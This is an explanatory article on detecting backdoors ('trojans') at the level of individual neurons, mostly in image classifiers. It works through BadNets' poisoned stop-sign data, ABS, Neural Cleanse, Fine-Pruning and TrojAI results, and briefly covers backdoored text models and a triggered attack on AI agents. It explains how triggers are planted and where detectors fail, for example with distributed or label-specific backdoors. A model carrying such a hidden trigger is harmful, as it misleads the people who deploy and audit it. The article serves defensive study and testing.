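# Finding compromised neurons in trained networks: how neuron-level backdoor detection works and where it fails

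## What a backdoor is and what makes a neuron compromised

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or transformation that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. Many papers use "trojan" to mean the same thing. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who slip altered examples into the training data from those who tamper with a finished model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The victims are people who train on data they did not collect, download a ready-made model, or pay somebody else to do the training. Neuron-level detection tries to find the individual units inside a trained network that carry the backdoor.

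### Stop signs and film reviews

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), whose *BadNets* was one of the first papers on the subject. They trained a network to find traffic signs in American road photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. To the training set they added copies of photographs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the sign, and they labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs its average accuracy was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for a network trained without the altered copies. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

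Here the yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label, the class the backdoored network assigns to inputs with the trigger. The 90.3 percent is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes inputs from the target class when calculating this rate. This makes sense because classifying a speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign is no evidence that the trigger worked. The 89.3 percent is the clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

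An attacker needs both figures to be high. A buyer who tests the sign reader on her own photographs gets about the same result as she would from a network without a backdoor, so she has no reason to look further. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions the error fell slightly.

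Text models can be backdoored in the same way. For example, a backdoored language model might classify film reviews correctly as favourable or unfavourable, except those that contain some odd phrase, all of which it marks as favourable. The trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure. *BadActs* (2024), a defence for text models, is based on the observation that such triggers shift the outputs of particular neurons.

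Models that write text or act for a user fit the scheme less well. In the attack on AI agents in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the trigger is a context and the result is an action that the model generates piece by piece. The attack success rate still applies, since one can count how often the attack succeeds. But there is no target label, which matters for detection because many methods go through the labels one at a time.

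### What there is to look at inside a network

A network computes its answer in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up together with a constant. That sum is the neuron's pre-activation. A simple function then turns it into the activation, the number that the neuron passes on. The usual choice in image networks, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a whole layer *i* this reads

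$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the constants and $\phi$ the function. The pre-activations are what stands inside the brackets. The final layer gives one raw score per label, the logit, and the label with the highest logit is the network's answer.

Image classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, whose units are grouped into channels. The units in a channel apply the same small set of weights at different places in the image, so the channel maps where one pattern occurs. Researchers studying backdoors in these networks count a whole channel as one neuron. In a language model, a neuron is usually one hidden unit of a feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every position in the text separately.

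Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of their own backdoored sign-recognition network, first over clean photographs and then over triggered ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons were active only when the yellow square was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. After the team retrained the network's final layers to recognise Swedish signs, the same neurons still responded to the square, and accuracy was 74.9 percent on clean signs but 61.6 percent on triggered ones.

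Neuron-level detection grew out of this idea that a few dedicated units stay inactive until the trigger appears, though the pattern varied between networks. The team found filters dedicated to the trigger in the first layer of the digit network but none in the first layer of the sign network. They suspected that the sign network built up its trigger detector over several layers because the sticker appeared at many sizes and angles.

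### What an auditor wants to know, and what she has

Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, so they had the trigger and could subtract clean activations from triggered ones. An auditor, meaning anyone who must decide whether to trust a finished model, does not have the trigger. She usually lacks the training data too, where a search for odd examples might have revealed the trigger. She does have the weights and usually a few clean samples. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Artificial Brain Stimulation, assumes at least one clean input per label. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) assumes a small set from the same distribution as the training data.

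An auditor may want to know whether the model has a backdoor (detection), which neurons carry it (localization), and whether removing those neurons removes it. Papers often conflate these questions, and a good result on one is taken as a good result on all, but a method can answer one without answering the others. Trigger reconstruction, which searches for an input pattern that sends every image to the same label, can show that a model is backdoored without identifying a single neuron. Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor without locating it, and Iwahana and colleagues describe a whole family of such methods. An auditor who deletes a fifth of a layer may remove the backdoor by deleting the right neurons along with many unrelated ones, but she has then learned little about which neurons carried it.

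Abbasi and colleagues use "localization" to mean estimating the trigger or the part of the image it occupies, whereas in neuron-level work it means identifying specific neurons. On the last step, *Lazare, veni foras* points out that neurons with little influence on ordinary predictions are natural candidates for pruning (permanent removal), but this does not show that a given pruning rule will remove the backdoor.

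### Three definitions of a compromised neuron

Localization presupposes that there is a fact about which neurons are compromised. The literature has at least three working definitions of that fact.

Under the first definition, from Liu and colleagues, a neuron is compromised if its activation, within a certain range, is the main reason the model predicts the target label. In their example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture and 70 on a triggered one, and the score for the label "car" rises sharply when the activation is around 70. An auditor can test for this without the trigger by setting the neuron's activation to different values and watching the logits.

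According to the second definition, a compromised neuron is one that responds very differently to triggered and clean inputs. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, made this exact under the name of trigger-activated change. For channel *k* of layer *l* and a set *D* of test images it is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\|_2,$$

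where $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's output on image *x* and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. In words: run each image twice, measure how far the channel's output moves, and take the average. (Iwahana and colleagues keep the sign of the difference, so that a neuron which the trigger switches off differs from one which it switches on.) The formula contains the trigger, and Zheng and colleagues say plainly that defenders cannot in general compute it. They offer it as a way to study backdoors.

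The third definition is causal. A neuron is compromised if removing it lowers the attack success rate. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, put a version of this in terms of loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. They take the average loss on triggered inputs, which is high in a backdoored network, and subtract the average loss after pruning the neuron:

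$$\alpha(F,l,k) = L_{bd}(F) - L_{bd}(F_{-\{(l,k)\}}).$$

A neuron counts as a backdoor neuron if its $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, so the number of backdoor neurons depends on the choice of $\tau$. Other researchers apply the causal test to a whole set of neurons at once. In *BDefects4NN* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a database of networks with backdoors planted in known neurons, zeroing the planted set must cut attack success by more than 50 percentage points. Both versions of the test again require triggered inputs.

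One might hope that the three definitions agree. A made-up network shows how they can fail to. Suppose that its last hidden layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and call the logit for "speed limit" minus the logit for "stop" the margin. The network reports a speed-limit sign whenever the margin is above zero. Let

margin = −10 + 2A + 0.1B + 6C.

Neuron A responds to printed digits, an ordinary feature of speed-limit signs, with an activation of up to 10. Neurons B and C respond to the yellow square, B with an activation of up to 8 and C with an activation of up to 2. On a clean stop sign, all three activations are zero and the margin is −10. Adding the square raises B to 8, C to 2 and the margin to +2.8, so the backdoor works.

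| Neuron | Change when the trigger appears | Margin on the clean sign with this neuron alone at its maximum | Margin on the triggered sign with this neuron removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +10 | +2.8 |
| B | 8 | −9.2 | +2.0 |
| C | 2 | +2 | −9.2 |

An auditor who uses the first definition ranks A first and C second. If she uses the second, she picks B, which reacts most to the trigger but has almost no effect on the answer. She picks C only if she uses the third definition, because removing C makes the network classify the triggered sign as a stop sign again. Removing A by mistake would make the network call a genuine speed-limit sign a stop sign, since that sign's margin of +10 comes entirely from A, and the yellow square would still work as before.

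Removing B shrinks the margin from 2.8 to 2.0, which lowers the loss slightly but doesn't change any sign's label. B would therefore count as a backdoor neuron under the loss version of the third definition if the threshold $\tau$ were small enough, but not if the definition used the attack success rate.

The causal definition can also miss neurons that carry the backdoor. If the network has a second copy of C, removing either copy leaves the margin at +2.8, so neither is compromised by the third definition, yet removing both ends the backdoor. Suppose instead that C's influence is split evenly between two neurons, each with a weight of 3. Removing either one stops the attack, but pushing either one to its maximum on a clean sign brings the margin only to −4, so an auditor who stimulates neurons one by one finds neither.

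The third definition is the one that matters for repairing a model. But applying either it or the second requires the trigger, so practical methods use substitutes that don't. Iwahana and colleagues report that the neuron scores of existing methods often agree poorly with trigger-activated change, and they blame this for incomplete removal. They may be right, but poor agreement does not by itself prove that a method has picked the wrong neurons. In the example, B has the largest trigger-activated change, yet it is the wrong neuron to remove.

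### What the methods assume

Behind the methods are five assumptions about how networks encode backdoors. Few methods need all of them.

1. A few neurons carry the backdoor. Xiao and colleagues call this the common assumption of the field, and the sign reader of 2017 fits it. Abbasi and colleagues nevertheless list "distributed encodings", backdoors whose effect is spread over many layers and filters, as a separate type.

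2. Those neurons are separable from normal function, so that an auditor can remove them at little cost in clean accuracy. This can fail: in the experiments of *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), pruning did not remove a backdoor carried by neurons that also did normal work.

3. Compromised neurons look unusual, even to someone who does not have the trigger. In the pre-activation paper, Zheng and colleagues assume that the trigger substantially shifts the average pre-activation of backdoor neurons and of no others. They add that their methods work only when this holds.

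4. The trigger works on any input and always leads to one target. Liu and colleagues build this into their account of the attacker. The original paper already had a counterexample, a digit network in which the trigger turned every digit into the next one up, with a success rate above 99 percent.

5. The single neuron is the right unit. Liu and colleagues assume that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target label, with no need to stimulate several that interact. Extending their method to groups would take little new code, they note, but the number of combinations to search would be far larger.

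## Stimulating neurons one at a time to find suspects

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) tests each inner neuron in turn against the first definition of a compromised neuron, by setting its activation to different values and watching the logits. Liu and colleagues took the idea from electrical brain stimulation, in which researchers apply a current to selected cells in a living brain and observe the effects.

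Stimulation only produces a shortlist of suspects, usually ten. For each suspect, the auditor searches for an input pattern that would drive the neuron to the suspicious value. She reports a backdoor only if such a pattern also makes the model misclassify other images.

### One neuron's effect on the answer

In Liu and colleagues' example, neuron α goes from 20 to 70 when the trigger appears, and neuron β in the same layer has an activation of 0 on the clean picture. The auditor runs the network up to that layer, keeps β at 0, replaces α's 20 with some number *x*, and runs the remaining layers. Repeating this for many values of *x* gives one curve per label, showing the label's logit as a function of *x*. Liu and colleagues call this the neuron stimulation function, written $Z_j(x)$ for label *j*.

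The curve for "car" is at 0.1 when *x* is 20 and peaks sharply at 1.2 when *x* is around 70. This peak is the backdoor, which the auditor has found without having the trigger. Stimulating β produces no such peak.

Liu and colleagues ask for only one clean image per label because the trigger is supposed to work on every picture. An ordinary class occupies a limited region in the space of possible activations, like a hill on a map. The backdoor has to produce "car" whatever else is in the picture, so it forms a ridge across the whole map at α = 70. Moving in the α direction from any starting point therefore crosses the ridge.

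### Why the curve is made of straight lines

Consider a neuron γ in the layer after α. It receives *x* times a weight, plus contributions from β and the other neurons in α's layer. The auditor holds those neurons fixed, so their contributions and γ's own constant add up to a single number $c_\gamma$. With ReLU, γ's activation is

$$f_\gamma(x) = \max(0,\; w_{\alpha\gamma}\,x + c_\gamma).$$

This function is flat on one side of $x = -c_\gamma / w_{\alpha\gamma}$ and a sloping line on the other. The bend is a turn point. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of several such functions. Between two neighbouring turn points all of them are straight, so their sum is straight too. ReLU then leaves the sum unchanged, sets it to zero, or, if it crosses zero, sets only the negative part to zero, which adds one new turn point. The same argument applies to every later layer, so each logit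 is a continuous chain of straight segments.

Such a chain can easily form a peak. With some invented weights, let

$$\gamma = \max(0, x-60), \quad \theta = \max(0, x-70), \quad \kappa = \max(0, \gamma - 2\theta),$$

and let the logit for "car" be $0.1 + 0.11\kappa$. At *x* = 20 all three neurons are at zero and the logit is 0.1. Above 60, γ pushes κ up until it reaches 10 at *x* = 70, where the logit is 1.2. Above 70, θ pulls κ down twice as fast as γ raises it, so κ is back at zero at *x* = 80 and stays there. The turn points at 60 and 70 come from γ and θ, and κ adds the one at 80.

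An auditor who computed every turn point would know the exact height of every peak, but there can be a great many turn points. If each layer has *N* neurons, the first layer after α can produce *N* turn points, which divide the range of *x* into *N* + 1 intervals. In each interval, each of the *N* neurons in the next layer can add another turn point, for a total of about *N*². After *k* layers, the worst case is of order $N^k$. With three layers of 100 neurons, that is about a million turn points for one stimulated neuron and one image. Real networks have far fewer, but the exact version of ABS still took hours to scan a complex model such as ResNet, a widely used deep image network.

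### Sampling the curve instead

Liu and colleagues therefore sample the curve. They start from the neuron's activation on the clean image and move in both directions, running the later layers at each new value. They can stop at zero on the way down, because ReLU never gives a negative activation. Activations have no natural upper limit, but every curve must be a straight line beyond its last turn point. So once each label's curve has kept the same slope for several samples, they take larger and larger steps to confirm that the slope stays constant, and then stop.

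Between the two ends, the algorithm takes more samples wherever three neighbouring samples do not lie roughly on a line, because a turn point must be nearby.

The algorithm can still miss a narrow peak. With the invented weights above, samples at 20, 50, 80 and 110 all give a "car" logit of 0.1, so the curve looks flat. The algorithm therefore samples different labels at different values of *x*. Suppose the logit for "airplane" is $1 - 0.05\kappa$ and is sampled at 35, 65 and 95, giving 1, 0.75 and 1. These values don't lie on a line, so the algorithm looks more closely at that stretch and finds the "car" peak at 70. This works because the labels share the hidden neurons that cause the bends, but a peak can still be narrow enough to fall between all the samples.

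### From curves to a shortlist

The auditor now has a curve for every combination of neuron, label and clean image. For each one she computes the lift, which is the highest point of the curve minus the logit that the label had before stimulation. She leaves out images that already belong to the label in question. For neuron *n* and label *j* she keeps only the smallest lift over the remaining images *s*:

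$$\text{lift}_j(n) = \min_{s\,:\,\text{label}(s)\neq j} \Big[ \max_x Z_j^{(n,s)}(x) - Z_j(s) \Big].$$

Then she sorts the labels by lift and subtracts the second-largest from the largest. Neurons with the widest gap go on the shortlist.

An example with invented numbers shows the purpose of both steps. A sign reader has three labels, and the auditor has one clean image of each. Each cell of the table contains two lifts, one from each image that does not belong to the label.

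| Neuron | Lift of "speed limit" (stop image, warning image) | Lift of "warning" (stop image, speed-limit image) | Lift of "stop" (speed-limit image, warning image) | Smallest lift for each label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14, 13 | 12, 11 | 1, 0 | 13, 11, 0 | 2 |
| Q | 16, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| R | 9, 8 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 8, 1, 0 | 7 |

Neuron Q has the largest single lift, but only on the stop sign. A backdoor neuron should work on any image, so taking the smallest lift eliminates Q. Neuron P works on every image, but it raises "speed limit" and "warning" almost equally, as a neuron would if it responded to a feature both kinds of sign share. The small gap between the two labels eliminates P. Neuron R has the lowest average lift for "speed limit" of the three, but it ranks first because it raises one label and does so on every image.

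Liu and colleagues saw the pattern of neuron P in a real network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. A compromised neuron and an ordinary one both raised the network's output for label 0, but the ordinary one raised the output for label 7 about as much.

The rule cannot eliminate an ordinary neuron that responds strongly to a feature of only one class. Neuron A in the earlier made-up network, which responded to the printed digits on speed-limit signs, would pass both steps easily.

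### Searching for a trigger behind each suspect

Another weakness of stimulation is that the auditor sets the activation by hand, and there may be no picture that produces it. Liu and colleagues describe a backdoored network for reading handwritten digits in which an ordinary neuron and a compromised one had similar curves, so both became suspects. When Liu and colleagues ran the network on all the inputs, including triggered ones, the ordinary neuron's activation never rose above 1.8, and its curve showed no lift at that value. A triggered image drove the compromised neuron to 10.4.

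They attribute the difference to what they call confounding. In a well-trained network, the same part of a picture influences many neurons, so it is hard to change the picture to raise one neuron's activation without affecting the others. A compromised neuron should be less entangled with other neurons, because the trigger has to work on any picture. This is an argument about what training tends to produce, and the mathematics of networks does not guarantee it.

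The second stage of ABS puts the argument to use by trying to build a trigger for each suspect. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which determines where the pattern covers the image:

$$x' = x \circ (1 - m) + t \circ m,$$

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. The algorithm begins with a random mask and adjusts *t* and *m* by gradient descent, in small steps that each reduce the loss

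$$w_1\,\Delta_{\text{others}} \;-\; w_2\,a_n(x') \;+\; w_3 \sum m \;-\; w_4\,\text{SSIM}(x, x').$$

Here $a_n(x')$ is the suspect neuron's activation on the altered image, and the minus sign in front of it means that the search favours large activations. $\Delta_{\text{others}}$ measures how much the other neurons in the layer have changed, which should stay small, as it was during stimulation. The sum over the mask penalises large triggers, with a heavy extra penalty beyond a size limit the auditor chooses. SSIM is a standard score for how similar two images look.

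The similarity term matters when the trigger is not a patch. Liu and colleagues also tested backdoors that react to two Instagram filters, which change every pixel and affect each picture differently. To find these backdoors, the algorithm searches for a simple transformation of the image, computed from each pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of its surroundings. Most of the weights had little effect on the results, but raising the weight on similarity to ten times its default cut the average score on one group of backdoored networks from 98 to 25 percent, presumably because the search could then hardly change the picture.

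This loss has no term for the target label. The search optimizes the pattern only to excite the suspect neuron, so if the pattern also sends images to one label, that is evidence about the neuron. A search for any pattern that produced the label could find one unrelated to that neuron.

ABS scores each suspect by its REASR, the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger. This is the share of clean inputs that the trigger sends to the target label. ABS builds the trigger on 30 percent of the clean images and tests it on the rest. For a model with ten labels and one image per label, it builds the trigger on three images and computes the score from only seven.

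To decide whether a model is backdoored, Liu and colleagues propose comparing the suspects' scores with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same model and flagging it if a suspect's score is an outlier. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released code instead uses a fixed cut-off of 88 percent.

### The 2019 evaluation

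Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. Most papers on defences at the time used fewer than ten. They made 170 of the backdoored models themselves, using nine triggers: five patches, two faint patterns spread over the whole image, and the two Instagram filters. For the patches and filters, they mostly made three versions of each model, with the trigger on 1, 9 or 50 percent of the training data. The other seven backdoored models came from earlier papers and included three traffic-sign detectors from Gu and colleagues.

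With one clean image per label and ten suspects per model, REASR on the backdoored models ranged from 77 to 100 percent, and most scores were 100. The lowest score came from one of the sign detectors, whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. The clean detector of the same type scored 5 percent, so the two were easy to tell apart, but a fixed cut-off of 88 percent would have misclassified the backdoored one as clean. On CIFAR-10 the margin was narrower, because the highest-scoring clean models reached 80 percent on features learned in ordinary training.

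Several suspects usually led to a working trigger. Depending on the network, two to eight of the ten had a REASR within five percentage points of the best, and the authors counted all of these as compromised. In one group of CIFAR-10 networks, triggers built from compromised neurons raised the highest logit from 10 to 113 on average, compared with 9 to 18 for triggers built from the remaining suspects. Optimising for all the compromised neurons together produced no better triggers than optimising for a single one.

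This is strong evidence that ABS could detect the backdoors of its day, but weaker evidence that it could locate the compromised neurons. Liu and colleagues did not test whether removing the neurons they identified stopped the attack, so they did not apply the causal definition. A neuron can lead to a working trigger without being necessary for the backdoor, as in the made-up network with two copies of neuron C.

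They also tried ABS without any clean images, instead generating one artificial image per label by searching for inputs that the model classified confidently. Of 23 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, 20 still scored at least 80 percent. They tested only one type of network this way and did not claim that the method would work in general.

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

The leading detection method in 2019 was Neural Cleanse, which does not examine individual neurons. For each label, it reconstructs the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to every image, and it flags the label if the patch is unusually small. Liu and colleagues ran both methods on the same models, running Neural Cleanse five times on each because its outcome depends on a random starting point. The table below gives results for four kinds of network. GTSRB is a collection of German road signs, and VGG-Face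 contains photographs of 2,622 people.

| Data and network | Labels | ABS, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, all training data | ABS running time | Neural Cleanse running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 10 | 98% | 22% | 67% | 115 s | 330 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 10 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 1,270 s | 1,370 s |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 43 | 98% | 33% | 67% | 1,580 s | 50,400 s |
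| VGG-Face, VGG16 | 2,622 | 100% | not finished | not finished | 18,300 s | over 96 hours |

The percentages are for pixel triggers, meaning patches and faint patterns, and they measure different things for the two methods. For Neural Cleanse, they are the share of backdoored models in which it found the right label. For ABS, Liu and colleagues averaged the REASR scores, which measure the share of images that the reconstructed triggers subverted. An average REASR of 98 percent could mean that ABS detected every backdoored model or that it missed a few. The gap is large enough that ABS would almost certainly still do better on a common measure, but the table doesn't show by how much.

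Neural Cleanse needs more than a few images because it has little else to guide its search. With only a few, it can find a small patch that sends all of them to a label that no backdoor targets. ABS also uses the suspect neuron to guide its search.

The trigger sizes in the comparison also favoured ABS. Most triggers covered about 6 percent of the image, which is at the edge of what Neural Cleanse can handle. On VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4 percent of the image, 40 percent of those at 6 percent, and none above that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the Neural Cleanse paper had already reported that the method becomes less effective when triggers cover more than about 6 percent.

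ABS handles large triggers only if the auditor sets the size limit high enough, although the ABS paper describes the method as insensitive to trigger size. When the limit was at least as large as the real trigger, REASR was 85 percent or higher, even for triggers that covered a quarter of the image. With the limit at 6 percent of the image, as in the main experiments, REASR fell to 33 percent for a trigger that covered 14 percent. An auditor does not know the trigger's size in advance, and later work showed that choosing a high limit has drawbacks.

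ABS took between about two minutes and five hours per model, while Neural Cleanse took between about five minutes and more than 96 hours. The times differ because Neural Cleanse works through the labels one by one, which is slow when there are many, while ABS works through the neurons. On the face-recognition network, ABS spent 18,000 of its 18,300 seconds stimulating neurons and the other 300 reconstructing triggers.

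### What the method takes for granted

Liu and colleagues call ABS a heuristic. It depends on the assumptions, listed earlier, that one neuron is enough to raise the target label and that the trigger works on any input. Both held for the models they built, but they say more advanced attacks could violate either one and make ABS ineffective.

If no single neuron is enough, the shortlist may contain nothing useful, and the second stage would then start from the wrong neurons. In the ABS paper's own tests, ABS still found backdoors trained to hide from it, but only when it examined 40 candidates per model instead of 10.

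The selection rule depends on the trigger working on any image. Suppose that neuron R in the table belonged to a label-specific backdoor, one that affected only stop signs, and that its lift for "speed limit" on the warning sign were 0 instead of 8. Its smallest lift for that label would then be 0, its gap would fall from 7 to 1, and it would drop off the shortlist. Liu and colleagues tried ABS on a network with ten label-specific backdoors, each of which turned one class into the next. They had to supply five more images per label, because such a trigger can't be detected using images of the wrong class. ABS found nine of the ten, but the test also raised more false alarms on clean models, because a pattern now had to work on only one class to look like a backdoor.

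An attacker might also accept a trigger that works on, say, 80 percent of images, or require several triggers together. The paper leaves both cases to future work.

### ABS in the TrojAI competition

A harder test soon followed in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams wrote detectors, and the standards institute NIST ran them on models without the teams knowing which ones had backdoors. NIST measured AUC and cross-entropy. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. The pass mark was a cross-entropy of 0.3465, half of what a detector gets by answering "50 percent" every time.

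The models in the first round sorted artificial street signs into five classes, as NIST's *image classification jun2020* describes. An entry from the company Perspecta, based on an enhanced ABS, passed with a cross-entropy of 0.281 and an AUC of 0.92 on models NIST had held back, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). One other team passed, with a better score.

On the page that accompanies the code, Liu explains that the competition version now also tries to raise the target label's logit when it reconstructs a trigger, instead of only trying to excite the suspect neuron. That is sensible for a competition in which only the verdict on the model counts. But it makes the search more like that of Neural Cleanse, and a trigger found this way is weaker evidence that the suspect neuron carries the backdoor.

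Two papers from the research group behind ABS show that it did badly without such additions. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that it classified 69 percent of models correctly on average over the first four rounds. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give separate results for rounds two to four in *EX-RAY*. The table shows the AUC on NIST's test models.

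| Round | ABS alone, Shen and colleagues | ABS alone, EX-RAY paper | ABS with EX-RAY | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two columns for ABS alone differ widely in round three, although the papers share most of their authors. The papers presumably used different versions or settings of ABS, which is a reason not to treat either score as definitive. NIST warns on its *Results* page that leaderboard scores apply only to the data set in question and do not measure a detector's general quality.

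Part of the decline came from the models. From the second round on, they had up to 25 classes instead of five, and many had label-specific backdoors. Some signs differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so a small patch could make a clean model classify one as the other. In the EX-RAY experiments on round two, ABS flagged 254 of 276 models with patch triggers, but also 218 of 552 clean ones. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit on trigger size to 3,200 pixels to cover the largest triggers in that round, ABS flagged over 400 of the clean models.

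In the fourth round the teams received only two to five clean images per class, down from ten to twenty, and ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models. The claim that one image per label is enough therefore seems to depend on how many classes the trigger has to work on. One image from each of ten classes provides ten tests of a trigger that has to work on all of them. But if the trigger has to work on only one class, the auditor can test it only on that class's images, and it is easy to find a meaningless pattern that makes the model misclassify two to five images.

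The neuron ranking also failed. In one backdoored model from the first round, Shen and colleagues found that the neuron carrying the backdoor ranked 134th after stimulation. ABS built triggers from the top ten neurons and missed the backdoor. Even a list of 40 candidates, which had been enough against backdoors designed to hide, would not have included that neuron.

ABS still did well on models that fitted its assumptions. Shen and colleagues found that it made no mistakes on 14 ImageNet models with 1,000 classes, seven of them clean and seven with a backdoor whose trigger worked on any image.

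EX-RAY and K-Arm address different failures. EX-RAY runs ABS unchanged, then discards any reconstructed trigger that works through the same neurons that normally distinguish the two classes. Because it only filters what ABS finds, it cannot recover a backdoor that ABS missed. The combination ranked first in rounds two and four at the time of submission.

K-Arm avoids committing to a fixed set of suspects early on. Its name comes from a problem in which a gambler must divide her coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. The "arms" are possible target labels, or pairs of an original and a target label. The scanner briefly optimises a trigger for every arm, then repeatedly picks one arm to continue with. It usually picks an arm whose trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly, but 30 percent of the time it picks at random, so an arm that started badly can still be picked later. In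 one model, the true target label had a larger trigger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation and only then stood out.

K-Arm also cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Speed became decisive when the competition moved on to object detectors, which find and label many things in one picture. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours per model on average, but the limit was ten minutes.

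Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the competition. This is a mixed result for localization, because when K-Arm flags a backdoor, the auditor gets a target label and a reconstructed trigger but no list of neurons.

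## Ranking neurons by their activations

Unlike ABS, which sets activations by hand, another family of methods runs ordinary inputs through the network and records how strongly each neuron fires. These methods rely on the second definition of a compromised neuron, that the trigger changes its activation a great deal. Two papers give good evidence for such a change. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) compares the distributions of last-hidden-layer activations on clean and triggered images. By all three distance measures it used, the difference was small in a clean network and large in backdoored ones. *UNIT* (2024) reports that individual backdoor neurons had much higher activations on triggered images.

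The trigger was available in both papers, but an auditor needs a substitute for it. Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and a method based on batch normalization require only the model and some clean images. Two other methods require the training data, and one of those also requires control of the training.

### Neurons that stay quiet on clean data

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the BadNets paper's finding that some neurons are inactive until the trigger appears. To look for such neurons, the auditor runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. She then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean images has dropped by more than a set amount, 4 percent in the paper. Finally, she fine-tunes the network, training it a little further on clean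 data.

In the made-up sign reader from earlier, neurons B and C don't fire on any clean sign, while A fires on speed-limit signs. The auditor would therefore remove B and C before A, which would eliminate the backdoor without changing how the network reads clean signs. But she would not learn that the backdoor depended on C alone.

Real layers contain many more idle neurons. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg describe three phases of pruning. The first removes neurons that respond to nothing, and neither accuracy nor attack success changes. The second removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack collapses. The third removes neurons that clean inputs use, and accuracy falls. In their three networks, the attack collapsed only after 68 to 82 percent of the layer was pruned, which would be 174 to 210 channels in a layer of 256. An auditor trying to identify the compromised neurons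 therefore learns little more than that they are among the quietest four-fifths of the layer.

The method worked better as a repair. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for a face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser with a noise-pattern trigger, and a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note trigger.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
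|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

The traffic-sign figures are high partly because any wrong label counted as a success. Fine-tuning alone did little for two of the networks. The proposed explanation is that training adjusts only neurons that some input activates, so fine-tuning does not correct a neuron that is inactive on all clean data, and pruning has to remove it. This is plausible, but it does not fit the face recogniser, where fine-tuning alone was enough.

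The method assumes that the backdoor is in neurons that normal inputs leave inactive. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg themselves showed that a backdoor can use neurons that the network also needs for normal inputs, and that pruning then cannot remove it without greatly reducing accuracy.

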